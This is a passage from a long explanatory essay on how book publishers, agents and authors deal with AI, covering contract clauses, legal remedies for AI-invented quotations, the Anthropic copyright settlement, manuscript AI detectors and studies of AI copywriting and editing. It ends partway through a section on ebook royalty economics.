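WIPO reported in 2024 that publishers and authors were working out new assurances about AI. These would limit how publishers use AI, confine that use to closed systems and prevent others from scraping the text. WIPO expected agreement on the language to take some time, which still seems true.

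### What agents can add

The agents who told Wired about their clauses against chatbot uploads haven't published the wording, but they are well placed to get similar clauses for other authors. According to the Authors Guild, an agent who has sold books to a publisher before should have an "agency version" of that publisher's standard contract, with better terms already agreed. If an agent wins an AI clause for a bestselling client and the publisher agrees to add it to the agency version, a first-time novelist at the same agency can get it without negotiating for it.

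Publishers may not agree to these clauses. In the commentary *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts*, an author who supports the clauses urges writers not to believe a publisher that calls its terms standard and unchangeable, but warns them that they won't get everything they ask for. The commentator has seen publishers use AI for summaries and copyediting, with poor results.

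The Authors Guild has found romance publishers particularly inflexible and gives Harlequin, which HarperCollins owns, as an example. When the Guild announced an earlier version of its model contract, it quoted an agent who called the contract "aspirational", a picture of what an agreement might look like in an ideal relationship.

Agents have not yet agreed on AI rules for themselves. The Association of American Literary Agents revised its ethics code in July 2026, effective 1 September, but left AI out, even though agents had ranked it among their top concerns in a recent survey by the association. According to Writer Beware's *The AALA Makes Significant Updates to Its Canon of Ethics*, the association's president, Regina Brooks, said it was circulating information among members but "waiting for things to settle out" before making anything formal.

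That makes some sense, since a rule about particular tools could be out of date within months. But the association had last revised the code in 2022, and another four years would be a long wait given how quickly AI changes. A rule requiring agents to tell clients when they put a manuscript into an AI system wouldn't depend on particular tools. It would bind only agents who belong to the association, and Writer Beware describes the code as essentially an honour system, although writers can complain to an ethics committee.

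### What the law offers a misquoted author

An author whose contract has no useful AI clause can still look to general law, starting with contract law. Authors Alliance notes that every contract contains an implied duty of good faith, which includes keeping to reasonable commercial standards. American courts have used this duty to stop publishers from rejecting a manuscript without giving the author real editorial feedback. Printing one false line by accident is probably careless rather than dishonest, but a publisher that kept using the line after the author pointed out the error would be much harder to defend.

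American false advertising law looks more promising. The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, also prohibits advertising that misrepresents the nature or qualities of a product. A made-up quotation arguably does this, because it gives readers a false sample of the book. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff need not be a direct competitor but must have suffered harm to a commercial interest in reputation or sales. An author who earns royalties has such an interest.

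The author would still have to show that the false line was likely to influence buyers and that it caused harm. Harm could be hard to show, because a good invented line might increase sales. The author would have a stronger case if the quotation made the novel look badly written or misrepresented its subject, and disappointed readers said so in reviews.

The publisher might also argue that the First Amendment protects the text on a book's cover. Courts have disagreed about this. The cover of an investment guide by the Beardstown Ladies, an Illinois investment club, advertised annual returns of 23.4 percent, which turned out to be far too high. Readers sued the publisher under state law. A California appeals court allowed their claim in 1999 because it considered the cover advertising, but a New York trial court dismissed a similar claim the following year. Neither case involved a false quotation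 or an author suing a publisher.

A claim for false attribution is weaker in the United States. Authors Alliance points out that American copyright law gives writers no right to be credited for their literary works and no general right against false credit. Writers have sometimes used the Lanham Act instead. In 1976 a federal appeals court sided with Monty Python after the broadcaster ABC cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute programme and still presented it as the group's work. In 1992 Stephen King stopped a film company from using the title "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man" for a film he had no part in making.

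Both decisions came before *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), in which the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods under the Act means whoever produced the physical goods. That makes it difficult to sue over who wrote the words. The Supreme Court left room for claims that an advertisement misrepresents what a product contains, so a misquoted author would probably do better to sue for false advertising. The Monty Python decision may be more useful to an author whose publisher imposed an AI edit, because that court also found that unauthorised cuts could infringe copyright.

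Defamation law would rarely help. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about quotations that a journalist had allegedly altered, the Supreme Court accepted that a false quotation can damage the speaker's reputation. But the words have to be defamatory, and a sentimental line about a harbour would only embarrass the author.

UK law fits the problem better because section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as author. The right also covers any part of a work, and the claimant doesn't have to show that the words were defamatory. WIPO lists protection against false attribution among authors' moral rights, which protect the connection between authors and their work, and considers this protection crucial for books put together with AI-generated content.

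A publisher could reply that its advertisement credits the author with the novel, which is true, and that one short sentence is not a literary work. *Noah v Shuba*, decided under the previous copyright act, helps the author. In that case, a magazine article quoted a doctor's guide to hygienic skin piercing and included words that the doctor had not written. The High Court found this to be false attribution. The added passage was short, but it was practical advice in an article, and a court might see a single line in an advertisement differently.

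The right would apply only to copy issued in the UK, not to an advertisement that ran only in America. British law also lets authors waive their moral rights in writing, so a novelist should check the contract for a waiver. Damages may be small, too. When the singer Dorothy Squires sued the News of the World over an article presented as her own words, the jury awarded £100 for false attribution and £4,300 for libel.

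No court in either country appears to have ruled on a quotation that an AI system invented for a publisher's own marketing copy. The use of AI may not change the result much, since these laws mainly cover what the publisher told the public. But it could matter in deciding whether the publisher acted in good faith, particularly if staff knew the tool made up quotations and nobody checked them.

Few authors will want to be the first to test this in court. Friedman doubts that a lawsuit over AI use would be worth the time and money, even for an author with a good claim, and a novelist would also be suing the company that sells their books. It would be cheaper to add a sentence to the next contract that requires every quotation in the marketing copy to match the final text and allows a few days to correct any that don't. A publisher should accept that more readily than a ban on AI, because it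 could keep using its AI tools and would only have to check the results.

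## Is it inconsistent for publishers to sue AI companies, penalise authors for AI text and use AI themselves?

Publishers can keep to every contract they sign and still hold other people to a stricter standard than themselves. Authors accuse them of doing this when they collect money from AI companies that used books without permission, then pay for those companies' products. Authors also object that publishers cancel books they suspect an AI system wrote, while using AI to write text of their own.

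The charge about money comes from an author who told Wired how frustrating it was to watch publishers get "massive settlements" and then embrace AI. "It feels like they're feeding at both sides of the trough," the author said, according to The A.V. Club. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Publishers say AI companies did wrong by using books without permission.
2. Publishers take money from AI companies for that use.
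3. Publishers buy AI tools that those companies made by using the books.
4. Anyone who condemns a practice should not buy what it produced.

Lawsuits, licences and the terms of one large settlement show how far the three factual premises are true. The principle in the last line is easier to dispute.

### The Anthropic settlement

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, brought the case, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on legally acquired books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without the owner's consent. He ruled that downloading books from pirate sites was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion instead of going to trial over the piracy, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

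Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that after lawyers' fees and costs, about $1.38 billion is left for 440,490 books, or $3,127 each. The first instalment, $2,203.56 a book, was due to go out in the week of 23 November. The rest depends on Anthropic's final payment, which is due within 30 days of its stock market flotation that month.

If a publisher still has exclusive rights to a trade book, it and the author normally split the money equally, getting about $1,560 each. If the publisher has given the rights back, the author gets all of it. Publishers qualify because an exclusive licence makes them the legal owner of the right to publish, while the author, who earns royalties from it, is the "beneficial" owner.

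If the payment for every claimed book were split evenly between author and publisher, publishers would receive about $689 million in total. The real total will differ, since some authors hold all their rights and some educational publishers are claiming well over half. Writer Beware estimates that Bloomsbury, a British publisher outside the Big Five, will receive about $21 million for 14,087 titles.

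The author who spoke to Wired was right that publishers are collecting a lot, but authors started this case and are sharing the proceeds. Publishers showed little interest until they heard the amount, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. But authors' groups supported the even split. Lieff Cabraser (2025), a law firm representing the authors, quotes a joint declaration in which the Authors Guild, Romance Writers of America and others called the plan "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

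The settlement is also narrower than the trough image suggests. Alsup let the case go forward only over piracy, so Anthropic is paying for how it obtained the books, not for training on them. WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* notes that the case could count as more of a win for AI companies than for publishing.

### What authors' groups objected to in September 2026

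Relations got worse once authors could see what their publishers had claimed. In early September, many found that publishers had claimed a share of the settlement for books whose rights had reverted to the authors years before. The publishers they named included all of the Big Five, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), and one author counted 16 such books.

Writer Beware suspected bad records and overworked staff more than greed. The evidence since then mostly supports this. By 8 September, authors had reported that HarperCollins had corrected its claims, and the head of Kensington, a smaller publisher, blamed a misunderstanding over a bulk form. Some errors were still in the system in November because the administrators had to review every correction by hand.

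On 18 September the Authors Guild and other writers' organisations made two demands that better records would not satisfy. In *Author Organizations Urge Publishers to Relinquish Anthropic Settlement Claims* (2026), they asked publishers to give up their share of the settlement for books long out of print, and to compensate authors whose books were left out of it because nobody had registered them.

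A publisher may still hold the rights to a book it stopped selling decades ago, because many contracts return them only if the author asks. The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and some contracts make registration the publisher's job. A publisher that forgot to register has cost the author about $1,560 a book. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for the loss, and the Guild hopes other publishers will do the same.

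Albanese (2026) reports in *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* that the textbook authors' association asked the judge to recognise how much harder the claims process is for individual authors than for publishers with more resources.

These disputes are all about how authors and publishers divide the money, so a publisher could settle them all in the authors' favour and still use as much AI as before.

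### Lawsuits and licences

By September 2026, authors had at least 15 lawsuits under way against AI companies and publishers had roughly 10, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026), which quotes Publishers Weekly at length. Hachette joined a suit against Google early in 2026. In May, Hachette, Macmillan and other publishers sued Meta together with the novelist Scott Turow.

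The publishers suing Meta argue that AI-generated books are already flooding Amazon "in volumes that materially displace human-authored works", according to the complaint quoted in Jezebel's *The Nation's Top Book Publishers Are Suing Meta and Zuckerberg* (2026). They want to represent a narrower group than the Anthropic settlement covers. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* objects that the proposed definition of this group leaves out ebooks without an ISBN, which excludes most self-published work.

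Publishers are also selling AI companies access to books. Publishers Weekly reported that HarperCollins's 2024 licence runs for three years and pays $5,000 a title, half of it to the author. The AI company, reportedly Microsoft, agreed to limit word-for-word reproduction and not to train on pirated content. The $5,000 it paid for permission is more per book than authors and publishers will share from Anthropic.

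Some people criticised the deal despite the money. Daniel Kibblesmith, who was offered it for a children's picture book, called it "abominable". The agent Robert Gottlieb asked what a three-year limit could mean when nobody can untrain a model. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, had doubts about the even split but liked that authors had to opt in.

Other deals have followed. The academic publisher Wiley earned $49 million from AI licensing in its 2026 financial year. In August 2026 Google launched Expert Intelligence, which lets people question an ebook they have bought. *La nueva herramienta de IA de Google consigue el beneplácito* (Militot, 2026) reports that the tool launched with more than 100,000 books, mostly non-fiction, from publishers including Macmillan and Penguin Random House. It answers from the book itself, and both Rasenberger and Penguin Random House's chief executive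 praised it.

The table compares what the Big Five are doing on each side of the trough.

| Publisher | AI companies it is reported to be suing | Reported deals with AI companies over books | Reported AI tools in its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | None named | Training licence, 2024 | Claude, ChatGPT, Jasper |
| Hachette | Google, Meta | None named | LLMs, products unclear |
| Macmillan | Meta | Google's Expert Intelligence | Google's Gemini, being introduced |
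| Penguin Random House | None named | Google's Expert Intelligence | None named |
| Simon and Schuster | None named | None named | Approved tools, not named; a ChatGPT workshop |

HarperCollins fits the author's image best, because it has filed claims for money from Anthropic's settlement and bought licences for Anthropic's Claude. Macmillan's position is less awkward, because it is suing one AI company and working with another. Nobody has reported a Big Five publisher buying tools from a company it is suing, though Hachette's suppliers are not public.

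### Kreizman's argument about fair use

The critic Maris Kreizman describes a different double standard in Literary Hub's *Why Are Publishers Suing Big Tech With One Hand and Embracing AI* (2026). Publishers have always been strict with authors about quoting other people's work. A singer's biographer, for example, can rarely print more than a line or two of a song without permission.

Kreizman wrote a humorous book based on a blog that paired images from television with text. Macmillan's lawyers would not let her use screenshots, so she bought every photograph through agencies, for a total of about $50,000. Meanwhile, AI companies say fair use entitles them to use whole books. To Kreizman, it feels as though publishing executives "have already given up".

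Her comparison is a good argument against the AI companies, which claim for free what an author has to pay for, but a weaker one against publishers. Macmillan's lawyers were protecting the company from a lawsuit, and a printed screenshot is much more likely to provoke one than an email drafted with Gemini. A publisher that cares only about legal risk can consistently be strict about photographs and relaxed about AI.

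It's also hard to say that Macmillan has given up when it is suing Meta. But Kreizman does show that the author bore the burden of her publisher's caution about copyright in her book, while the publisher benefits from being less careful about its software.

### Does a lawsuit commit a publisher to avoiding AI?

Publishers have a strong reply to the principle in the fourth premise. They are suing over copying without permission or payment, and they can object to that without objecting to the technology. A songwriter who sues a radio station for unpaid royalties doesn't have to stop listening to the radio. Rasenberger made a similar point on behalf of authors in Publishers Weekly (2025): "We're not suing to get rid of AI. We're suing for control and compensation."

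On this view, publishers can consistently sue AI companies and sell them licences. Property owners commonly charge people who want to use their property and take action against those who don't pay. Nor does a victim who is compensated for a past wrong have to boycott the company that committed it. If that were required, many authors would be inconsistent too, since a third of the novelists in the Cambridge study used AI in their writing process.

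The third premise is also doubtful. As part of the settlement, Anthropic stated that none of its commercial models had been trained on the two pirate libraries in the case, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The Guild tells authors elsewhere that all the major LLMs have been trained on pirated books. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic's covers only those two libraries. Even so, nobody can assume that the Claude licences at HarperCollins paid for a product made from the books in the settlement.

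This reply is incomplete, because in the Meta case the publishers object not only to unlicensed copying but also to AI books pushing human ones out of the market, which a licence fee would not prevent. A publisher that makes this argument has accepted that AI text can damage people who write for a living. It can answer that an AI-written back-cover description doesn't compete with a novel, but the description does compete with a copywriter's work.

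The New Publishing Standard, a trade site, argues that publishers defend authors against AI while treating the loss of other people's jobs as efficiency. Its examples include Hachette's David Shelley, who described AI answering in seconds the questions about orders that bookshops used to ask by phone. Publishers are legally consistent, because copyright law protects books and not jobs, but they are morally inconsistent if they present themselves as defenders of human work in general.

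So the complaint about money mostly fails as a charge of contradiction, but two smaller complaints remain. One is that publishers could ask their AI suppliers to promise not to train on pirated content, as HarperCollins did with the company that licensed its books. None of the five is known to have obtained that promise for the tools its staff use. A publisher that calls piracy theft in court should at least want to know whether those tools were trained on pirated content.

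The other complaint is about how money is shared. Authors get half of the settlement and half of the licence fee. When a publisher saves money by having an LLM write its publicity, the author gets none of the saving and may get worse publicity. That is probably what annoys authors about the trough, and a publisher can't answer it by pointing out that lawsuits and software are separate matters.

### "Shy Girl"

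The simpler charge is that publishers punish authors for AI text but use it themselves, even though the same objection applies in both cases. Entangled Text draws this contrast in *Big Five publishers use AI tools quietly while fighting* (2026), but it sells AI software to writers and has an interest in making publishers look hypocritical.

The best-known case is *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard first published herself. Hachette's British arm released it in autumn 2025, and Hachette's Orbit imprint planned an American edition for April 2026. For months readers complained online that the prose seemed artificial. The day a New York Times reporter approached Hachette with evidence of AI use, the company cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one, after what it called "a thorough and lengthy review of the text".

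Ballard says she wrote the book and that the person editing it used AI without her knowledge. She told the newspaper she was pursuing legal action. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* lists what remains unknown: what evidence the reporter brought, what Hachette's review involved and whether Ballard had a chance to respond.

The timing raised doubts about Hachette's motives. Publishers Weekly reported that the industry consultant Thad McIlroy found it hard to believe nobody there had seen the online discussion, since publishers buy self-published books largely because people are talking about them. Hachette said it was protecting "original creative expression and storytelling". Noorda thought the company was responding to the market more than to an ethical principle, because it became concerned only after readers objected.

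Other deals have collapsed with less public evidence. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), a polemical blog post, describes one for a crime novel by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry. Macmillan's Minotaur imprint had reportedly agreed to pay $2.4 million for two books after a 14-bidder auction. On 29 July Falade's agents withdrew the manuscript, saying they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI. Falade said the work was his own and that he had dated drafts, notes and messages, and nobody has established that AI wrote it.

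In November another author lost her agent after a British imprint of Penguin Random House, reportedly Cornerstone, ran her manuscript through the AI detector Pangram. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) reports that she produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but they did not remove the suspicion.

Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, but in the other two cases agents ended the relationship, so "cancel" doesn't describe all three exactly. The difference may not matter much to an author, because an agent has little choice once publishers stop trusting a manuscript.

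### AI detectors and false accusations

At the start of 2026, no Big Five publisher had announced a policy of screening manuscripts. By November, Friedman had written that Penguin Random House openly said it uses AI detection. The Authors Guild had already responded with *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026), its guidance on detectors and undisclosed AI use. It warns that many authors fear being wrongly accused by editors, readers or "imperfect AI detectors", and asks authors to be open about their own AI use.

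Detectors are usually AI models themselves. Their developers train them on many texts by people and by LLMs, and the detector then estimates which group a new text resembles. It has no record of how the author wrote the text.

Even an accurate detector can flag the work of many honest authors if few manuscripts contain AI text. Suppose a publisher screens 1,000 manuscripts with a detector that flags 95 percent of AI-written manuscripts and 1 percent of human-written ones. These rates are illustrative, not Pangram's.

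| AI manuscripts among the 1,000 | Correctly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | About 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 300 | 285 | 7 | 2% |

The same flag from an AI detector is much weaker evidence against a novelist with a long record of writing her own books than against an anonymous submission from a source known for AI text. A publisher that treats every flag alike will be most unfair to the authors least likely to have used AI.

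A correct flag also doesn't prove that an author lied. If Ballard's account is true, a detector could have been right that her novel contained AI text, and she would still have been honest about writing it.

Authors also have trouble proving their innocence. Friedman points out that writers can use AI throughout revision, so a stack of drafts shows little about who wrote them. If neither a detector score nor drafts can settle the matter, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and at present that is usually the author. Noorda expects some authors who never used AI to be accused of it, and *The detection wars* (Lynch, 2026) reports similar concerns about due process from Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors.

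A publisher could reduce the danger by treating a flag as a reason to talk to the author. Before cancelling anything, it could show the author the flagged passages, have an experienced editor read them and put its reasons in writing.

### Why an AI novel differs from an AI email

Even if publishers handle suspicions of AI use badly, they have good reasons to treat an author's text differently from their own. People who buy a novel are paying for the author's words, not the emails the publisher sent while producing it. The Authors Guild similarly says of *Shy Girl* that readers want a connection with a human author and feel cheated if they find there wasn't one.

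Standard contracts also require authors to guarantee that their text is original, which the Guild interprets as meaning that a human created it. American courts and the Copyright Office have held that purely machine-generated material isn't eligible for copyright. A publisher that pays for exclusive rights to such a novel may find that anyone can print the same text. But it loses very little if nobody owns the copyright in an advertisement.

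So publishers aren't being inconsistent merely by using AI. A publisher can refuse an AI novel and still let an employee draft a meeting summary with ChatGPT, because it sells the novel, not the summary.

Friedman told Marketplace that publishers and agents are privately trying to work out how much AI assistance means "we could lose more money than we stand to make". A company that decides on these commercial grounds is consistent, but it can't also claim that it dropped a book to defend human creativity.

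### Testing the line between operational and creative work

Hachette's distinction between operational and creative uses is the most developed attempt to say where AI belongs. Four ordinary tasks show where it works.

| Task | Does Hachette treat it as creative? | Could AI text pass as the author's words? |
|---|---|---|
| Back-cover copy | Probably not, as short marketing text | Yes, if it includes quotations |
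| Rejection letter | Its spokesperson ruled it out, though the FAQ doesn't mention it | No |
| Cover art | Yes | No |
| Line edit | Unclear | Yes, anywhere in the book |

Using AI to write **back-cover copy** looks operational unless the copy quotes the novelist. Readers know that the publisher wrote the description, and few will care how, but they will assume that the novelist wrote any line in quotation marks. If an LLM invented the line, the publisher has sold AI text as an author's work, which is what it suspects dishonest authors of doing. One invented sentence does much less harm than a whole novel passed off this way. But the publisher can no longer say that readers are buying only the author's words, because the invented sentence helped to sell them the book.

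Hachette's spokesperson forbade using AI to write rejection letters, but the company's definition gives no reason to, since the letters don't reach readers and using AI for them replaces no novelist, designer or translator. The rule is still sensible, for a reason that has little to do with creativity. Agents read rejection letters to learn what an editor thought, and a generated letter may describe an opinion that nobody held.

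Cover art is the clearest case on paper, because Hachette's list includes designers and illustrators. Going by Bot Mutiny's account, Hachette may be the publisher, or one of the publishers, where AI helped to design covers. If so, it broke its own rule unless the rights holders agreed. Another publisher may have had no published rule to break. A rough image that an art director uses to explain an idea and then throws away is also easier to defend than a finished cover.

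Line edits are the most problematic use of AI. Hachette's definition doesn't protect editors' work, and the company counts grammar checking as operational. But anything an LLM rewrites goes straight into the novel, which is why the Authors Guild opposes AI line edits.

People in publishing disagree about whether it is acceptable to use AI for editing. Keith Riegert, president of the Stable Book Group, told Publishers Weekly that he avoids AI for choosing titles, covers and illustrations but uses it for developmental editing, which deals with a book's content and structure. Slashdot's extract shows that the Guild would prohibit this use.

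An author who unknowingly accepts an AI line edit from the publisher could also end up in Ballard's position. If a detector then flagged the chapter, the publisher could cancel the book for a breach it had caused itself. There is no account of this happening at a Big Five house, but an author would struggle to prove it without a record of which edits came from AI.

Hachette distinguishes between uses of AI by whose job the AI is doing. A better test would be whose words people think they are reading. Under that test, publishers could use AI to draft catalogue keywords, but not to invent quotations, secretly rewrite a novel or write opinions presented as an editor's. The test doesn't settle cover art, where the main issue is the designer's livelihood.

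The charge about AI text holds in this narrower form, and it is stronger than the charge about money. Publishers can use AI and refuse to publish AI novels without being hypocrites, but not if they let AI words pass as an author's, or if they expect authors to disclose AI use or lose a contract while refusing to say where they use it on the same author's book. Hannah Bowman, an agent who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, told Publishers Weekly after *Shy Girl* that everyone involved needs to be open about AI use "by any party". A publisher could start by listing where it used AI on each book and sending the author that list with the request for a guarantee.

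## What is a publisher worth to an author if AI does part of its work?

An author who received such a list might reasonably ask what the publisher had contributed. One author who spoke to Wired had already asked, if publishers are going to hand everything to a machine, "Why can't an author do that themselves?" The A.V. Club relays the question without an answer.

The argument depends on AI doing the publisher's work well enough that it hardly matters who types the prompt, and on the author being able to buy whatever else the publisher provides or manage without it. If both are true, the publisher is taking most of a book's income in return for something close to what a chatbot subscription provides.

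The first condition is hard to reconcile with the other complaints to Wired. Invented quotations in marketing copy suggest that AI does the job badly. That gives a publisher good reason to check its copy, but it gives an author no reason to use the chatbot in the publisher's place.

### AI as a copywriter

Recent experiments have used AI to advertise phones, a think tank's report and goods on a shopping site. A novel is harder to describe than any of these, but the experiments show what an LLM can do in ordinary advertising work.

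Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 Americans two advertisements for an imaginary phone, one made by people and the other by AI tools. The AI version was preferred by 59.1 percent. It did best when the ads appealed to expert authority (63 percent) or to the phone's popularity (62.5 percent). When the ads warned that time was running out, the two versions did about equally well. People who correctly identified the AI ad were 21.2 percentage points less likely to choose it.

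Eight hundred people is a large sample, but they saw only four pairs of ads, one for each type of appeal. The pictures differed as well as the words, and about a third of the comments praised the AI ads' colours or how well the image matched the text. In an earlier experiment by the same team, all the ads had the same picture and an older model wrote one-line messages. The result was close to a tie, with 51.1 percent choosing an AI line. Encouragingly for authors, though, a researcher with no training in advertising picked the AI ads from the output of three models, which is roughly what a novelist at home would do.

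People can prefer one ad to another without responding to it more often. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on ads for a think tank's annual report. The teams with AI made 50 percent more ads per worker, and independent raters thought their text was better, but teams of two people produced better images. When the researchers ran the ads on X, drawing about five million impressions, ads from both kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

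The AI teams' ads were also more alike. That may not matter for an annual report, but a back-cover description has to show readers how a thriller differs from the others in the bookstore.

The largest test, reported in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), measured purchases at an international online retailer. The retailer employed one of the researchers and had hired two others as consultants. In December 2023, about 4.8 million shoppers saw either the usual product descriptions or the same descriptions with AI text added. The added text raised sales by roughly 2 to 3 percent. But nearly half of the retailer's own products had little or no description to begin with, so part of the gain probably came from having any text at all. In another test, on 1.2 million products, AI rewrites of the sellers' own Google ad titles had no detectable effect on sales.

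The author who spoke to Wired has a point about routine copy. An LLM can write it about as well as a person can, and an author can get much the same copy from an LLM as a publisher can. The author may even get better copy, because they will immediately notice any line the LLM made up about their novel. None of these experiments tested whether the copy was accurate, or whether it conveyed a book's voice without giving away the ending.

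### AI as an editor

The evidence on editing is much less favourable to AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed and revised after reading an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models and compared the results.

The models made larger changes than the students did, and all in the same direction, while the students' changes varied. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 percent more adjectives. The students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 percent.

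Some edits changed the meaning. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages didn't outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, produced a grammatical sentence that no longer made sense, in which the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits but America still wasn't ready.

These were student essays, and the models were small and cheap. The comparison was with writers revising their own work, and a professional editor might have changed more than they did. Still, the pattern should worry a novelist, because cutting a third of a first-person narrator's pronouns and adding adjectives would change who the narrator seems to be.

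A translation study, *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), comes closer to an editor's job because it involved changing somebody else's text. Human editors changed 52.2 percent of the segments in drafts by human translators, while AI models changed between 87 and 99 percent. The texts included literature, but the models were Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which are open models, and stronger systems might make fewer changes.

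Much of a line editor's skill lies in leaving good sentences alone, so neither an author nor a publisher can yet replace a good editor with a chatbot. A publisher that hands its line editing to an LLM gives up one of the most valuable things it offers authors.

### How readers respond when they know

An author working alone would also have to decide what to tell readers about using AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. The experiments kept the writing the same and varied only whether people believed AI had produced it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 percent when people believed it had, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an account from Berg's business school. The penalty also applied to work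 described as written by a person with AI's help. None of the researchers' attempts to reduce it, such as presenting the AI as a collaborator, worked reliably.

A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 Americans one of two very short stories, both written by Claude. Some readers saw a human author's name, some saw Claude's, and some saw none. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none, and differences that small could easily be chance. But readers guessed that the stories with a human name had taken about two and a half hours to write, and those with Claude's name six minutes.

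The two results conflict less than they seem to. The gap between the human and AI labels in the smaller experiment is about 4 percent, which is too small to detect reliably with a sample of 254. Todasco and Cesare also found that readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it. That matters because novels depend heavily on recommendations.

Buyers who don't know about the AI seem much less bothered. Dibia's *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an analysis of 14,419 self-published genre novels. Some with substantial AI text sold in commercial numbers and displaced books without it from high chart positions, and none of them disclosed the AI text. Readers may even like the prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had AI models and 28 writers from leading American writing programmes imitate passages by 50 award-winning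 authors, and readers preferred the imitations by AI trained on copyrighted books.

Dibia's own study examined what suspicious readers write, using 863 reviews of three stars or fewer for 78 non-fiction Amazon bestsellers. In 4.4 percent of the reviews, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, but the figure was 35.1 percent for books about generative AI. Star ratings can hide the problem, since the book with the most suspicious reviewers still averaged 4.1 stars. Most of the books for which several reviewers independently gave specific evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, were self-published.

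That suggests a use for publishers that has little to do with the tasks they perform. *When bots write books* (The Week, 2026) cites research finding that the share of new books on Amazon containing AI-generated text rose from 23 percent in 2023 to about half in 2025. As that share grows, a familiar publisher's name could become a useful sign that a person wrote the novel. This would work only if readers trusted the publisher, which gives publishers a commercial reason to be careful with their own use of AI.

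None of these studies tested what happens when a person wrote the novel and AI wrote only the back cover.

### What a publisher still supplies

Copy is a small part of what a large publisher provides. An author who left would have to replace the rest or go without.

| Service | Can an author get it alone? | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | Rarely; the author pays the costs instead | Very little |
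| Printed books in shops | Online, yes; in many shops at once, rarely | Better sales forecasts |
| Sales of translation, film and audio rights | Yes, usually through an agent | Cheaper translation and narration, which many authors oppose |
| Publicity contacts | Yes, by hiring a publicist | Pitches cost almost nothing to write, so journalists get far more of them |
| Human editing | Yes, from freelancers | Cheap feedback, but a risk to the author's voice |

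The advance is the part of a publisher's contribution that is hardest to replace, because the author normally keeps it even if the book fails. A self-published author takes that risk personally and also has to pay an editor and a designer. Cheaper software reduces those costs but doesn't give the author any money up front.

Print is nearly as difficult. An author can sell online through a print-on-demand service, which prints each copy after a customer orders it. Bookshops are less keen on these books, because they expect a trade discount and the right to return unsold copies, and because they buy from sales representatives they already know. Getting a novel onto the front tables of several hundred shops in its first week takes warehouses, lorries and somebody willing to pay for the returns.

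AI may be making publicity contacts more valuable. Russo, writing for Page One Media, says journalists used to get several hundred emails a day and now get thousands, more than they can read. Russo relies on relationships with them instead of mass emails. A publicist has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. When anyone can produce a competent pitch in seconds, a competent pitch no longer attracts attention, and it helps if the journalist recognises the sender.

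The number of self-published books in the United States rose by 39 percent in 2025 to 3.5 million, The Week reports. If a bestselling author left a publisher, readers would still look for the next book, but a lesser-known author who left would have to get noticed among all the other books.

Authors should also compare the alternatives with what publishers provide now. Russo says that over two decades publishers cut copyediting, fact-checking, advertising and advances. An author whose publisher offers a modest advance, a light edit and a press release gives up much less by leaving than one whose publisher sends them on tour.

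The second condition is therefore partly true. An author with money and patience can buy editing, design and publicity and hire an agent to sell rights, but would then be running a small publishing company. This would not get the author away from AI either, because freelancers may use it without saying so, as Friedman warns.

### The money on one ebook

Suppose a novel sells as an ebook for $9.99. The retailer usually keeps 30 percent, which leaves $6.99. A large publisher usually pays the author 25 percent of what it receives, or about $1.75 a copy. A self-published author on Amazon's 70 percent royalty gets $6.99, minus a small delivery charge based on file size. That is about four times as much per copy.

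The advance changes the comparison. Until royalties have covered it, the publisher's author gets no further money from each sale, so a self-published author catches up at this number of copies:

copies = (advance + the author's own costs) ÷ $6.99

The table assumes that the self-published author spends $5,000 on editing, a cover and promotion. The last column gives the sales at which the advance has "earned out" and the publisher starts paying royalties again.

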